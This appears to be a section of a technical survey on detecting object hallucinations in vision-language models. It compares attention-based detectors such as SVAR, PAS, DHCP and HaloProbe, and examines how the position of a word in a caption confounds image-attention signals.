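PAS is 4.7 points better than SVAR on average, but almost nine tenths of that advantage comes from Shikra. Jiang and colleagues had already warned that SVAR works less well on that model. When Hoang-Xuan and colleagues changed the decoding method, PAS stayed between 83.5% and 84.2% on LLaVA-1.5 with COCO.

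They also tested attention to other kinds of token in layer 0 as a detector. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, attention to the image scored 84.1%, almost the same as PAS. Attention to the prompt scored 83.9%, and attention to the start-of-sequence token 83.1%. PAS's advantage over SVAR on this model therefore seems to come from the choice of layer and to have little to do with measuring attention to text instead of the image.

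The result for the start-of-sequence token is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because this token is the same in every input and contains no information about the image. In layer 0, the text tokens contain none either, because no earlier layer has passed it to them. But a longer caption dilutes the share of attention on the start-of-sequence token, just as it dilutes the share on the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute the similar results to the rule that all the shares must sum to 1. If the amount of text drives them all, PAS may largely measure how late a word comes. Zohrabi and colleagues report a similar weakness in SVAR, whose advantage for real objects disappears or reverses at most positions when they compare words equally far into a caption.

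### Classifiers trained on whole attention patterns

*DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) keeps the differences between image patches that SVAR and PAS discard. Its detector receives the attention on every image token from every head in every layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is 576 × 32 × 32, or 589,824 numbers. A two-layer network with 128 hidden units uses them to detect hallucinations, and its first layer alone has about 75 million weights. Because the input size is fixed, models with a variable number of image tokens, such as Qwen2.5-VL, need images of a fixed resolution.

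This design also lets the network learn which parts of the image receive attention. Other detectors use that information more directly. For example, *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) measures how widely attention spreads over the image, and *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) decodes the image tokens with the logit lens.

Zhang and colleagues trained DHCP on 326,448 POPE-style yes/no questions about 18,136 COCO images and tested it on questions about other COCO images and, without retraining, on photographs from another dataset, GQA. They trained a separate detector to judge whether a whole caption contains a hallucination. The table gives F1 scores for finding hallucinations. The last column shows what a detector would score by flagging every caption.

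| Model | Yes/no, COCO | Yes/no, GQA | Captions, COCO | Flagging every caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.2 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 38.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.1 | 44.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 76.2 | 46.7 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 47.6 | 75.8 | 63.9 |

The results on COCO questions are strong, since flagging every answer would score only 20 to 25. But DHCP counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a "no" about an object that is in the picture. On the original POPE questions, such misses made up about 87% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and 80% of LLaVA-1.5's. For these models, the detector mostly flags answers that overlook an object, the opposite of hallucinating one.

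The detector may also have learned how POPE constructs its questions. Zhang and colleagues reversed every answer that DHCP flagged, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 85–88% to 96–98%. All four models did best on random questions before the correction, but afterwards they did best on popular questions, which ask about a small set of common objects. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of such questions could learn which answers are likely for those objects.

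On GQA, precision for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 87% to 42%, so most warnings were false alarms. More varied training data helped a little. Adding two other datasets to COCO raised F1 for Qwen2.5-VL from 52.9 to 58.1 on questions about ImageNet photographs.

DHCP was less effective at detecting hallucinations in captions. For InternVL, it was barely better than flagging every caption. Zhang and colleagues think that averaging attention over the whole caption hides the signal from the few hallucinated tokens, and they suggest training on individual tokens. When they applied Qwen2.5-VL's caption detector to Flickr30k, a different collection of photographs, its F1 was 53.6, compared with 53.1 for flagging every caption. The detector still did better than chance, correctly classifying 54% of the hallucinated captions and 73% of the others.

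Wen and colleagues compared DHCP, which uses hundreds of thousands of attention weights, with SVAR, which uses their sum. They tested both on individual objects in captions, using 3,500 COCO images for training. DHCP had a higher AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 (81.8% against 80.9%), but SVAR was ahead by 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.7 on InternVL-2.5. DHCP was therefore no clear improvement over SVAR with this much training data. Wen and colleagues were testing their own detector, so they may not have tuned DHCP as carefully as its developers would.

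DHCP also had mixed results when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. On questions about Pascal VOC, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 92.2% after training on VOC and 77.8% after training on POPE. The AUROC dropped similarly for Qwen2.5-VL, from 91.2% to 73.1%, but stayed at about 79% for InternVL-2.5.

### Adding attention to other signals

A detector can also combine image attention with simpler features of the caption. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) used 42 numbers per object. Of these, 32 are the average image attention of each of the 32 heads, and the other ten cover the object's relative position, how often the caption mentions it, and several measures of the model's confidence. They trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

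The data came from captions of 5,000 COCO images and 5,000 BDD100K street scenes, with 80% used for training. The models tested were InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. With gradient boosting, AUROC ranged from 87.4% to 92.1%. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, the token's log probability alone gave an AUROC of 71%, compared with 91% for the full set of features. AUPRC, with hallucinated objects as the positive class, was 73% in that test, while guessing would give about 19%.

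Fieback and colleagues ranked the features with LASSO, a regression method that shrinks the coefficients of less useful inputs towards zero. On average, the number of mentions came first, image attention second and relative position last. The ranking uses the largest coefficient among 32 heads for attention, which gives it more chances to rank highly than a single feature has. Position may still matter despite its low rank, because the third feature carries much of the same information. That feature adds up the log probabilities of all the words so far, so it falls as the caption grows.

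MetaToken uses the number of times a caption mentions an object, because real objects often come up several times and hallucinated ones usually only once. This count is available only when the caption is complete, so MetaToken can check a finished description but cannot stop the model before it writes a hallucinated object.

Fieback and colleagues also tested whether better detection improves captions. They used LURE, an earlier method that marks suspicious objects and has a second model rewrite the caption. On InstructBLIP's captions, LURE's own rule flagged 42% of the real objects, and rewriting raised CHAIR_I from 10.4% to 10.9%. MetaToken, set to catch 70% of hallucinations, flagged 9% of the real objects, and rewriting lowered CHAIR_I to 9.8%. But on mPLUG-Owl, which hallucinated far more, flagging every object gave the lowest CHAIR_I, 12.1%, so a selective detector did not help there.

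The classifiers were trained and tested within the same dataset, so their results do not show how well MetaToken would handle a new kind of image.

### What a detector needs to run

The calculations are fast. Fieback and colleagues needed 0.07 seconds per image to compute the features and less than 0.004 seconds to classify the objects in 1,000 captions. Training took half a second for logistic regression and 54 seconds for gradient boosting. For DHCP, one pass through more than 300,000 training examples took 30 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL's attention data.

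Storing the attention weights takes more memory. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 18 gigabytes for SVAR and PAS, 16 for a detector that uses only output probabilities, and 30 for internal confidence. A program could in principle avoid most of the extra memory for attention by saving only the weights from object tokens. For a sequence of 700 tokens at 16-bit precision, the weights from one object token take 1.4 megabytes, while the full set takes about 1 gigabyte. However, fast implementations of attention often never store the full set, so developers may have to change the code or recalculate the weights they need.

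All these detectors need the model's attention weights, which its text output does not include. Someone who receives only a caption from a commercial service therefore cannot compute SVAR or PAS, although the company running the model could. Users of an open model can run the detectors themselves, but they have to adapt them to each model. For SVAR, they have to choose a suitable range of layers. They have to retrain DHCP and MetaToken on captions or answers with known errors, because one model's attention heads do not correspond to another's.

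## Does image attention reveal the hallucination, or only how late the word comes?

In LLaVA-1.5, the total attention from a word to the image mostly reflects how late the word comes in the caption. Hallucinated objects also tend to come late, so counting the tokens before a word detects them about as well as SVAR or the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). Image attention adds more to what position provides in some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, and when a classifier receives each head's attention separately.

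### Simpson's paradox

A difference between two groups can point one way overall and the opposite way in every subgroup. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The following invented numbers show how it can arise with image attention:

| | Early words | Late words | Share that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.24 |

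Hallucinated objects have more image attention than real ones among both early words (0.32 versus 0.30) and late words (0.22 versus 0.20). But their overall average is lower, because 80% of real objects come early, when every word has more image attention, and 80% of hallucinated ones come late. The averages are 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28 for real objects and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.24 for hallucinated ones.

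A detector that flags words with low attention would look useful on these data. If every word had exactly the attention in the table, the detector's AUROC would be 0.64 over all words, but 0 within the early words or within the late words, because in each group it would rank every real object as more likely to be hallucinated than every hallucinated one. A detector that ignored attention and flagged late words would have an AUROC of 0.80 over all words.

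Zohrabi and colleagues found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model describe 5,000 COCO images and averaged image attention over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the layers SVAR uses. Attention fell later in the caption for both real and hallucinated objects. At most positions, hallucinated objects had at least as much image attention as real ones, but real objects had the higher average over the whole caption.

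Their measure adds up attention to only the 20 image tokens that receive the most from each word, while SVAR adds up attention to all 576. A word that concentrates its attention on a few patches therefore scores higher on their measure than one that spreads the same total over the whole picture. The reversal might be weaker for the full sum.

### First and repeated mentions

Repetition also distorts the comparison. The model attends to the image more when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, even if the object is hallucinated. Captions often mention real objects several times but hallucinated ones usually only once. At any position in the caption, more of the words for real objects are therefore repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image.

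Suppose that at a given position, every first mention of an object has an image attention of 0.30 and every repeat has 0.20, whether or not the object exists. If half of the real words are repeats but only a tenth of the hallucinated ones are, the real words average 0.25 and the hallucinated words average 0.29. The hallucinated words have the higher average only because fewer of them are repeats.

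Position thus makes low attention look like a sign of hallucination, while repetition has the opposite effect. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. The higher attention they found for hallucinated objects when comparing position by position therefore seems to come mostly from repetition.

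Averaging over layers can hide further differences. In the first ten layers, attention to the image at the first mention of an object fell steeply as the caption went on, and was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, it stayed fairly steady and was sometimes higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones. In those cases, a detector that uses low attention as a sign of hallucination would rank the real objects as more suspect.

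### HaloProbe's correction

Position and repetition help predict hallucinations, so a detector should use them. But a network that receives them alongside thousands of attention values may rely on these easy clues and learn little from attention. HaloProbe, a detector by Zohrabi and colleagues, separates the two kinds of evidence by training two networks.

Let *a* stand for the model's internal signals, mainly attention, and *e* for the word's position and repetition. For the main network, the researchers balance the training data so that half of the examples are real at every value of *e*, for instance by repeating examples of the rarer class. Position and repetition then no longer predict the label by themselves. The network's output *f* is the probability that an object is real in these balanced data. Because both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

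$$f=\frac{P(a\mid \text{real},e)}{P(a\mid \text{real},e)+P(a\mid \text{hallucinated},e)}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{P(a\mid \text{real},e)}{P(a\mid \text{hallucinated},e)}$$

The right-hand side is a ratio that compares how likely these internal signals are for real and hallucinated objects. Balancing changes how common each class is at a given position, but not how the signals are distributed within each class, so the ratio also holds for ordinary captions.

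A second, very small network estimates *g*, the probability that an object is real given only its position and repetition, from the original unbalanced data. Multiplying the odds *g*/(1 − *g*) by the ratio above gives the odds after seeing both kinds of evidence. As a probability, this is

$$P(\text{real}\mid a,e)=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals suggest a hallucination, with *f* = 0.3, but the word comes early in the caption, where 90% of objects are real, so *g* = 0.9. Then *fg* is 0.27 and (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*) is 0.07, so the probability that the object is real is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79. Later in the caption, where *g* might be 0.5, the same signals would give a probability of 0.3. HaloProbe would accept the early object and flag the late one.

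For LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe's main network receives 4,102 numbers per object, of which 4,096 describe attention. These are the mean and entropy of each head's attention on its 20 most attended image tokens, at the step that produces the word and at the next step. The other six numbers cover position, repetition and the model's confidence. HaloProbe can therefore assess a word only after the model has generated one more token.

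### What attention adds to position

HaloProbe's AUROC was 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained on the image attention of separate heads had reached 90.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, though on different images.

HaloProbe's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 90.0%, compared with 84.6% for a version that received only random noise. Its precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% treat real objects as the positive class, so they are higher than they would be for detecting hallucinated objects, the task most users care about. Combined with the share of real objects, they imply that HaloProbe caught about 57% of the hallucinated objects and that about 70% of its warnings were correct. Zohrabi and colleagues list the 95.8% next to a recall of 72.3% for the earlier network, but the two are not comparable because the 72.3% is the share of hallucinated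 objects that network caught.

To see which features mattered, they replaced some of them with random noise and trained the detector again:

| Features that HaloProbe received | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5 |
| All except model confidence | 92.9 |
| All except position | 92.0 |
| Attention and model confidence only | 92.1 |
| All except attention | 82.8 |
| Position and repetition only | 81.7 |

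AUROC fell by almost 11 points without attention, but by only 1.4 without position and repetition. The network can still estimate position from image attention, which falls as the caption grows, so the small loss does not show that position hardly matters.

Zohrabi and colleagues addressed this problem by making real and hallucinated objects equally common at each position in the test set, so that knowing the position no longer helped. The main network's AUROC was 87.7% on this balanced set and 92.3% on ordinary captions. Position therefore accounts for some of the performance, but most of it remains. The network also uses repetition and model confidence as inputs, although removing any one of these features from the full detector lowered its score by less than a point. The attention of individual heads evidently contains information about hallucination that position does not.

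Balanced training raised accuracy on the balanced test from 72.5% to 77.6% but barely changed how well the network ranked objects. With unbalanced training, the AUROC was 87.6%, practically the same. The benefit was clearer for objects mentioned at unusual positions. For hallucinated objects at positions 10 to 30 and real ones at positions 110 to 130, HaloProbe's average accuracy was 62.3%, while an ordinary network scored 52.7%, little better than guessing. HaloProbe still does poorly on these words, partly because *g* favours the wrong answer for them.

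### Counting tokens as a detector

Chen and colleagues test how well position alone can detect hallucinated objects. Their baseline scores each object by the number of caption tokens before it, and a variant divides this number by the caption's length. Neither needs access to the model, so both also work on captions from a commercial service, though the variant needs the finished caption.

They compared position with seven detectors on captions of 5,000 COCO images. They scored only the first mention of each object, which avoids the problem of repetition. Two of the detectors use only the model's output probabilities:

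- negative log-likelihood flags words to which the model gave a low probability;
- entropy flags words chosen when the model's probabilities were spread over many options.

The other five use the model's internal states. They are SVAR, PAS, internal confidence and two detectors that compare hidden states:

- Contextual Lens, which looks for the image token whose hidden state is most similar to the word's;
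- GLSim, which combines the word's similarity to the image patches most relevant to the object with its similarity to the end of the prompt.

The next table gives AUPRC in percent, with hallucinated objects as the positive class.

| Model | Guessing | Position | Position ÷ length | SVAR | PAS | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 51.4 | 54.4 (GLSim) |
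| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 60.7 (GLSim) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 73.1 (internal confidence) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8 | 37.2 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 50.5 (SVAR) |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 48.1 | 39.8 | 48.1 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.5 (GLSim) |

On both LLaVA models, position alone beat SVAR, and position divided by length also beat PAS. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all seven detectors. Average AUROC over the six models was 81.3% for SVAR, 81.2% for PAS, 79.7% for position and 80.5% for position divided by length, compared with 70% to 72% for the two detectors that use output probabilities.

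If anything, the comparison favors the detectors. Position has no settings to choose, but for models that the original papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues chose the layers for SVAR and PAS by testing different settings on 500 other labeled COCO images.

PAS shows how a detector can measure position without using it directly. As the caption grows, it dilutes layer-0 attention to everything before it, so the caption's share of attention tends to rise with each token. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the objects, so a score that always rose with position would have the same AUROC as position itself. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAS had an AUROC of 84.0%, and position had 83.4%.

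Hoang-Xuan and colleagues instead take a high PAS as a sign that the model is in an "alternative operating mode" in which it ignores the image. They did not compare PAS with the word's position. Such a mode also would not obviously explain why attention to the fixed prompt detects hallucinations almost as well as PAS does.

### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS each had a rank correlation with position of at least 0.70. The scores need not depend on position, since these correlations could also arise if all four detected hallucinations and hallucinations came late. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of objects directly.

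One intervention removed every complete sentence before an object and recomputed the object's score. This moves the object closer to the start but also deletes whatever the earlier sentences said. The other replaced each earlier sentence with a generic one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced," which changes the meaning but keeps the object in roughly the same position. Both interventions used only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, so that there was enough text to remove.

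A score that depended only on position would fall after removal and stay the same after replacement. Suppose removal lowered a detector's score by 1.00 standard deviation and replacement lowered it by 0.07. Position would then account for the remaining 0.93, or 93% of the drop. The shares in LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

| Detector | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | 20% |
| GLSim | 67% |
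| SVAR | 93% |
| PAS | 98% |

Internal confidence did not change, because it uses only image tokens, which come before the caption and cannot attend to it. Scores from output probabilities stayed the same or rose, probably because a word is more surprising without the sentences before it.

SVAR and PAS showed a similar dependence on position in the other models. Removal had a smaller effect in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4 than in the older models, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the internal signals of newer models may depend less on position. But the dependence did not clearly weaken further in the next versions. Relative to how far the objects had moved, the effect in Qwen3.5-9B was similar to that in Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3.5-8B was similar to InternVL2.

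The 93% and 98% describe how the average score changes, not how much of the detector's accuracy comes from position. If removing text shifted every object's SVAR score toward "real" by the same amount, the ranking of the objects would not change, and SVAR could still separate real from hallucinated objects at the new position. The experiment shows that position strongly affects the scores, but a different test is needed to determine whether they contain any other information.

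### What happens without the picture

Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, then ran the detectors again. A detector that measures how well the image supports a word should fail on this test, because a blank image supports none of the words. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, internal confidence and both scores from output probabilities dropped to chance or below. Contextual Lens and GLSim scored slightly above chance, while SVAR and PAS hardly changed.

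The same happened with SVAR and PAS in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. The two detectors can separate real from hallucinated objects about as well when the model has never seen the photograph as when it has. Without the photograph, the information they use must come from the caption, including how many words precede the object.

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to identify language-based errors, which the model makes even without the photograph. On these errors in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal detectors beat the two that use output probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the remaining errors, the output probabilities did as well as the best internal detector. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, the output probabilities did better than all five.

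Internal detectors may therefore be weakest when the model misreads something in the picture. If it mistakes a coat for a cat, its attention and image tokens may look much as they would for a real cat. But these errors are harder to isolate than the language-based ones, because a grey image is unlike the model's training images, and this alone could change its prediction.

### Small objects first

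Position works as a detector because captions usually list objects in a certain order. Chen and colleagues suggest that models mention large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later. Their prompt, which asks for the smallest and least obvious objects first, breaks this pattern. A blind user might want such a description.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B's reordered captions, hallucinations came much earlier, and position, SVAR and PAS became much worse at detecting them. SVAR and PAS fell close to chance and did worse than internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. The comparison used only objects that appeared in both the original and the reordered caption of the same image, so the drop was not caused by a different set of objects. The drop was similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP and smaller in the other three models.

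The opposite instruction, to begin with the most obvious objects, slightly improved position's performance relative to the other signals. Averaged over the six models, position divided by length had an AUPRC of 51.4%, ahead of SVAR at 50.1% and PAS at 50.0%. The published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B match those for the ordinary prompt to every decimal place, so the model may have ignored the instruction, or the figures may come from the same run. Without that model, position and SVAR both average 49.7%, and PAS averages 48.7%.

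Other changes mattered less. Position remained competitive when Chen and colleagues sampled captions at random instead of decoding greedily, and when they used a language model to remove words that CHAIR had mistaken for objects. This filtering removed between 10% and 15% of the objects in the captions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, but the detectors' relative performance changed little.

### Where image attention does add something

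On Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR does better than word position. Its AUPRC is 50.5%, compared with 37.2% for position and 20.8% for guessing, and its AUROC is 79.3%, compared with 73.9% for position. Replacing the photograph with a grey image lowered SVAR's performance on this model but not on LLaVA-1.5, so SVAR on Qwen3-VL depends on both the word's position and the picture.

The difference is larger on Objects365, another collection of photographs with labelled objects, where Qwen3-VL's hallucinations do not reliably come late. Position had an AUPRC of 48.4%, barely above the 43.7% expected from guessing, while SVAR reached 67.7%. Position alone therefore cannot explain SVAR's result on these images. Image attention can contain a useful signal, as the PAS and SVAR papers claim, but LLaVA-1.5, the model on which much of the research relies, is a poor model for demonstrating it.

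The signal is not necessarily stronger in newer models. On Qwen3.5-9B, SVAR's lead over position on COCO shrank to six AUPRC points (49.5% against 43.5%), and Chen and colleagues found SVAR even less sensitive to the image than on Qwen3-VL. On InternVL3.5-8B, SVAR scored 35.5% and position 30.0%.

Combining detectors gives another measure of what each one adds. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and then added the other scores in groups. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

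| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position in this model. The output probabilities, which are weak detectors by themselves, raised the AUPRC by 0.05 even when added after all the others. The size of each gain depends partly on the order, because a detector added late can improve only on what the earlier ones missed. But SVAR and PAS were added right after position, so the order favored them. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position at the same step, while the output probabilities helped less.

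### Separate heads at the same position

SVAR averages over heads, which may discard much of the useful information. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, record how each head divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the caption so far. They work out each head's usual division when the model names an object that is in the image, then measure how far the head departs from it at a given word.

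Each hallucinated object was paired with the nearest available real object in the same caption to control for position. The difference in attention between the two was computed for every head, and the resulting pattern was compared across two separate halves of the data. Across captions and yes/no questions in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the cosine similarity between the halves ranged from 0.76 to 0.996. Removing the usual trend in attention with position changed the similarity by only about 0.03, so the remaining difference in position within pairs does not explain the pattern.

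The pairs do not control for repetition, however. Mentions of real objects are more often repeats, so a hallucinated first mention may be paired with a later mention of a real object. The heads' attention could then differ consistently within pairs because only one word is new. Restricting the pairs to first mentions would test this.

As a detector, the separate heads do much better than their averages. On captions of COCO images, Wang and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on three versions of the attention data and obtained these AUROCs, in percent:

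| Model | All four sources, averaged over heads | Image attention only, separate heads | All four sources, separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.7 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.0 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.3 | 92.5 | 95.5 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version that averaged the heads scored about as well as position alone did in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used other images. Keeping the heads separate added about ten points. If position alone reaches an AUROC of only 83% to 85%, it cannot explain one above 90%, so the separate heads must contain information beyond position. This agrees with HaloProbe's result on data balanced by position.

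Individual heads can also change in opposite directions, which explains why their average is so uninformative. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated words by how their attention differed from that of real words at similar positions, and found three clusters: one with unusually low attention to the image, one with unusually high attention to the image, and one with unusually high attention to the caption. A rule that flags low image attention would catch only some of these hallucinations and rate others as especially trustworthy.

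The extra information in the heads may not be about the picture. A small set of common objects accounts for many hallucinations, and a trained classifier might learn to recognise those words from the heads' attention. It could then flag "chair" because the model often hallucinates chairs, not because this image lacks one. Testing the classifier on object types absent from its training data would show how much of its performance remains. A grey-image test like the one Chen and colleagues ran on SVAR would also help.

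### Is position only a confounder?

A confounder affects two things and so makes them appear related even if neither affects the other. Position in the caption is a confounder if hallucinations come late because the model has already named the obvious objects, and image attention also falls late but for a separate reason. In that case, comparing words at the same position is the right correction.

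A word's position affects image attention, because each new word takes some attention away from the image. If low image attention in turn made the model invent objects, it would be one way a late position causes hallucination. Holding position constant would then remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Suppose image attention depended only on position, at 0.30 for all early words and 0.20 for all late ones, and the lower attention caused the extra errors among late words. Real and hallucinated objects at the same position would have identical attention, just as they would if the lower attention had no effect on errors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, real and hallucinated first mentions at the same position get nearly the same image attention, which is therefore compatible with lower attention either causing errors or having no effect on them. The result shows only that average image attention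 is of little use for telling such words apart.

The prompt that asks for small objects first is more informative, because it changes which objects come early. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B's errors moved much earlier in the caption, where there was less text to dilute attention. If dilution were the main cause of hallucination, the errors should still have clustered late. This suggests that the difficulty of the object matters more than the amount of text before it. The prompt may also have caused some of the early errors, since asking for things that are hard to see encourages guessing. To test whether attention has its own effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the word in the same position.

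## Does it matter more how much the model looks, or what it looks at?

The content of the attended patches seems to matter more than how much attention the image gets. In LLaVA-1.5, most hallucinated objects disappear from the caption when researchers erase the few image tokens that the model attends to most when naming them. Studies have found that hallucinated objects get less total image attention than real ones, the same amount, or more, depending on the layers and the task.

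### Conflicting results on the amount

SVAR relies on hallucinated objects having lower image attention than real ones in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5. *Same Attention, Different Truths* had the 7B model describe 500 COCO images and found no systematic difference between hallucinated and real objects in layers 20 to 27. When the model named an object, image attention was high in the first two layers and fairly low in layers 3 to 19. In layers 20 to 27 the image received more attention than the text, and after that its share fell again. For other words, the image received little attention after the first two layers.

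The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* also reports matching average attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B, though the range of later layers differs by model. The paper concludes that insufficient image attention does not cause hallucination. That goes further than the evidence, since equal averages in later layers don't rule out a difference in earlier ones. The comparison also doesn't account for how late each word comes in the output.

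*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. It measured attention at the tokens leading up to an object's name instead of at the name itself. Before hallucinated objects, image attention was lower than usual in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones.

The sampling rule complicates the result. It discarded every real object after the first hallucination in a caption, because the text might already have gone wrong by then. The remaining real objects in such captions therefore always come before the first hallucinated one. More text dilutes image attention, so this order alone could explain the lower values for hallucinated objects in early layers, but not their higher values in later layers.

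Hu and colleagues also found less attention per prompt token and per caption token before hallucinated objects, which they interpret as weaker reliance on the prompt and the earlier text. But the average per token can fall as the text grows, even when the text as a whole gets more attention. For example, 50 caption tokens that share 40% of the attention average 0.8% each, while 150 tokens that share 60% average 0.4% each.

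In yes/no questions, the link between image attention and errors depends on the correct answer. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked models about actions, such as "Is someone washing a cup?" for a photograph of a person holding one, and measured the image's share of attention in the last layer. Wrong answers had less image attention than right ones when the correct answer was "yes", and more when it was "no". In multiple-choice questions, image attention did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

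In both cases, image attention is higher in the group where the model said "yes", so it may simply accompany that answer, whether or not the answer is right. The published precision and recall imply that about 98% of LLaVA-1.5's errors on questions that named an object were wrong "yes" answers. A rule that treats low image attention as a warning sign would therefore target the other 2%, the wrong "no" answers.

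This pattern may also explain why OPERA did badly on these questions, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 52.2% with ordinary beam search to 42.5% with OPERA. According to Wang and colleagues, OPERA's implementation rewards attention to the image during the first ten tokens. If more image attention is associated with "yes" answers, rewarding it could produce more wrong ones from a model that already answers "yes" too often.

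| Study | Where it measures attention | Layers | Image attention for hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (SVAR) | Object's name | 5–18 of 32 | Lower |
| *Same Attention, Different Truths* | Object's name | 20–27 of 32 | About equal |
| Hu and colleagues | Tokens before the name | Early layers of 36 | Lower |
| Hu and colleagues | Tokens before the name | Middle and deep layers of 36 | Higher |
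| Wang and colleagues | Answer about an action | Last | Lower for a wrong "no", higher for a wrong "yes" |

Much of the disagreement about captions comes from differences in which layers are measured and where words fall in the caption. Zohrabi and colleagues found that image attention in LLaVA-1.5 falls steeply over a caption in the first ten layers but not in the last ten. Hallucinated objects come late in captions, so on average they will tend to get less image attention than real objects in early layers and as much or more in later ones.

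Position can't explain the yes/no result, because the answer comes at the same point every time. That result also concerns verbs and a single layer, so it may not carry over to objects in captions. It does show that a model can give the image the same amount of attention when it answers one question correctly and another incorrectly.

### Reading the attended patches

If real and hallucinated objects receive equal amounts of attention, the difference may lie in what the attended patches contain. *Same Attention, Different Truths* tests this by using the logit lens to decode the three image tokens that an object's name attends to most in layers 20 to 27. For a real suitcase, the tokens decoded to "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated cell phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to any word for a phone. For a hallucinated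 handbag, it attended to clothing folds or shadows that decoded to "bottle".

The paper turns this into a detector. It first selects nouns that put more than 15% of their attention on the image in these layers. It then compares each noun with the three decoded words, accepting synonyms and parts of words, and flags the noun if none of them matches. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images:

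| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens check of attended patches | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SVAR | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The most useful comparison is with internal confidence. Both methods apply the logit lens to image tokens, but internal confidence searches the whole image, while the new check considers only the patches the model attended to. The new check scores better, which suggests that attention helps by showing where to look for evidence, even if the total amount of attention is a weak signal of hallucination.

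The size of the improvement is less certain because the result depends on the number of patches. Going from one patch to five lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.67 and raised precision from 0.59 to 0.81. Three patches gave the best F1, but the researchers may have chosen that number on the same images they used for the comparison. They also report each detector at a single threshold, without an AUROC.

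The paper also doesn't compare the check with word position. But as with internal confidence, the image tokens it decodes don't change as the caption gets longer, so position can affect only which three patches the method selects. This detector is therefore less likely than SVAR to be just a measure of word position.

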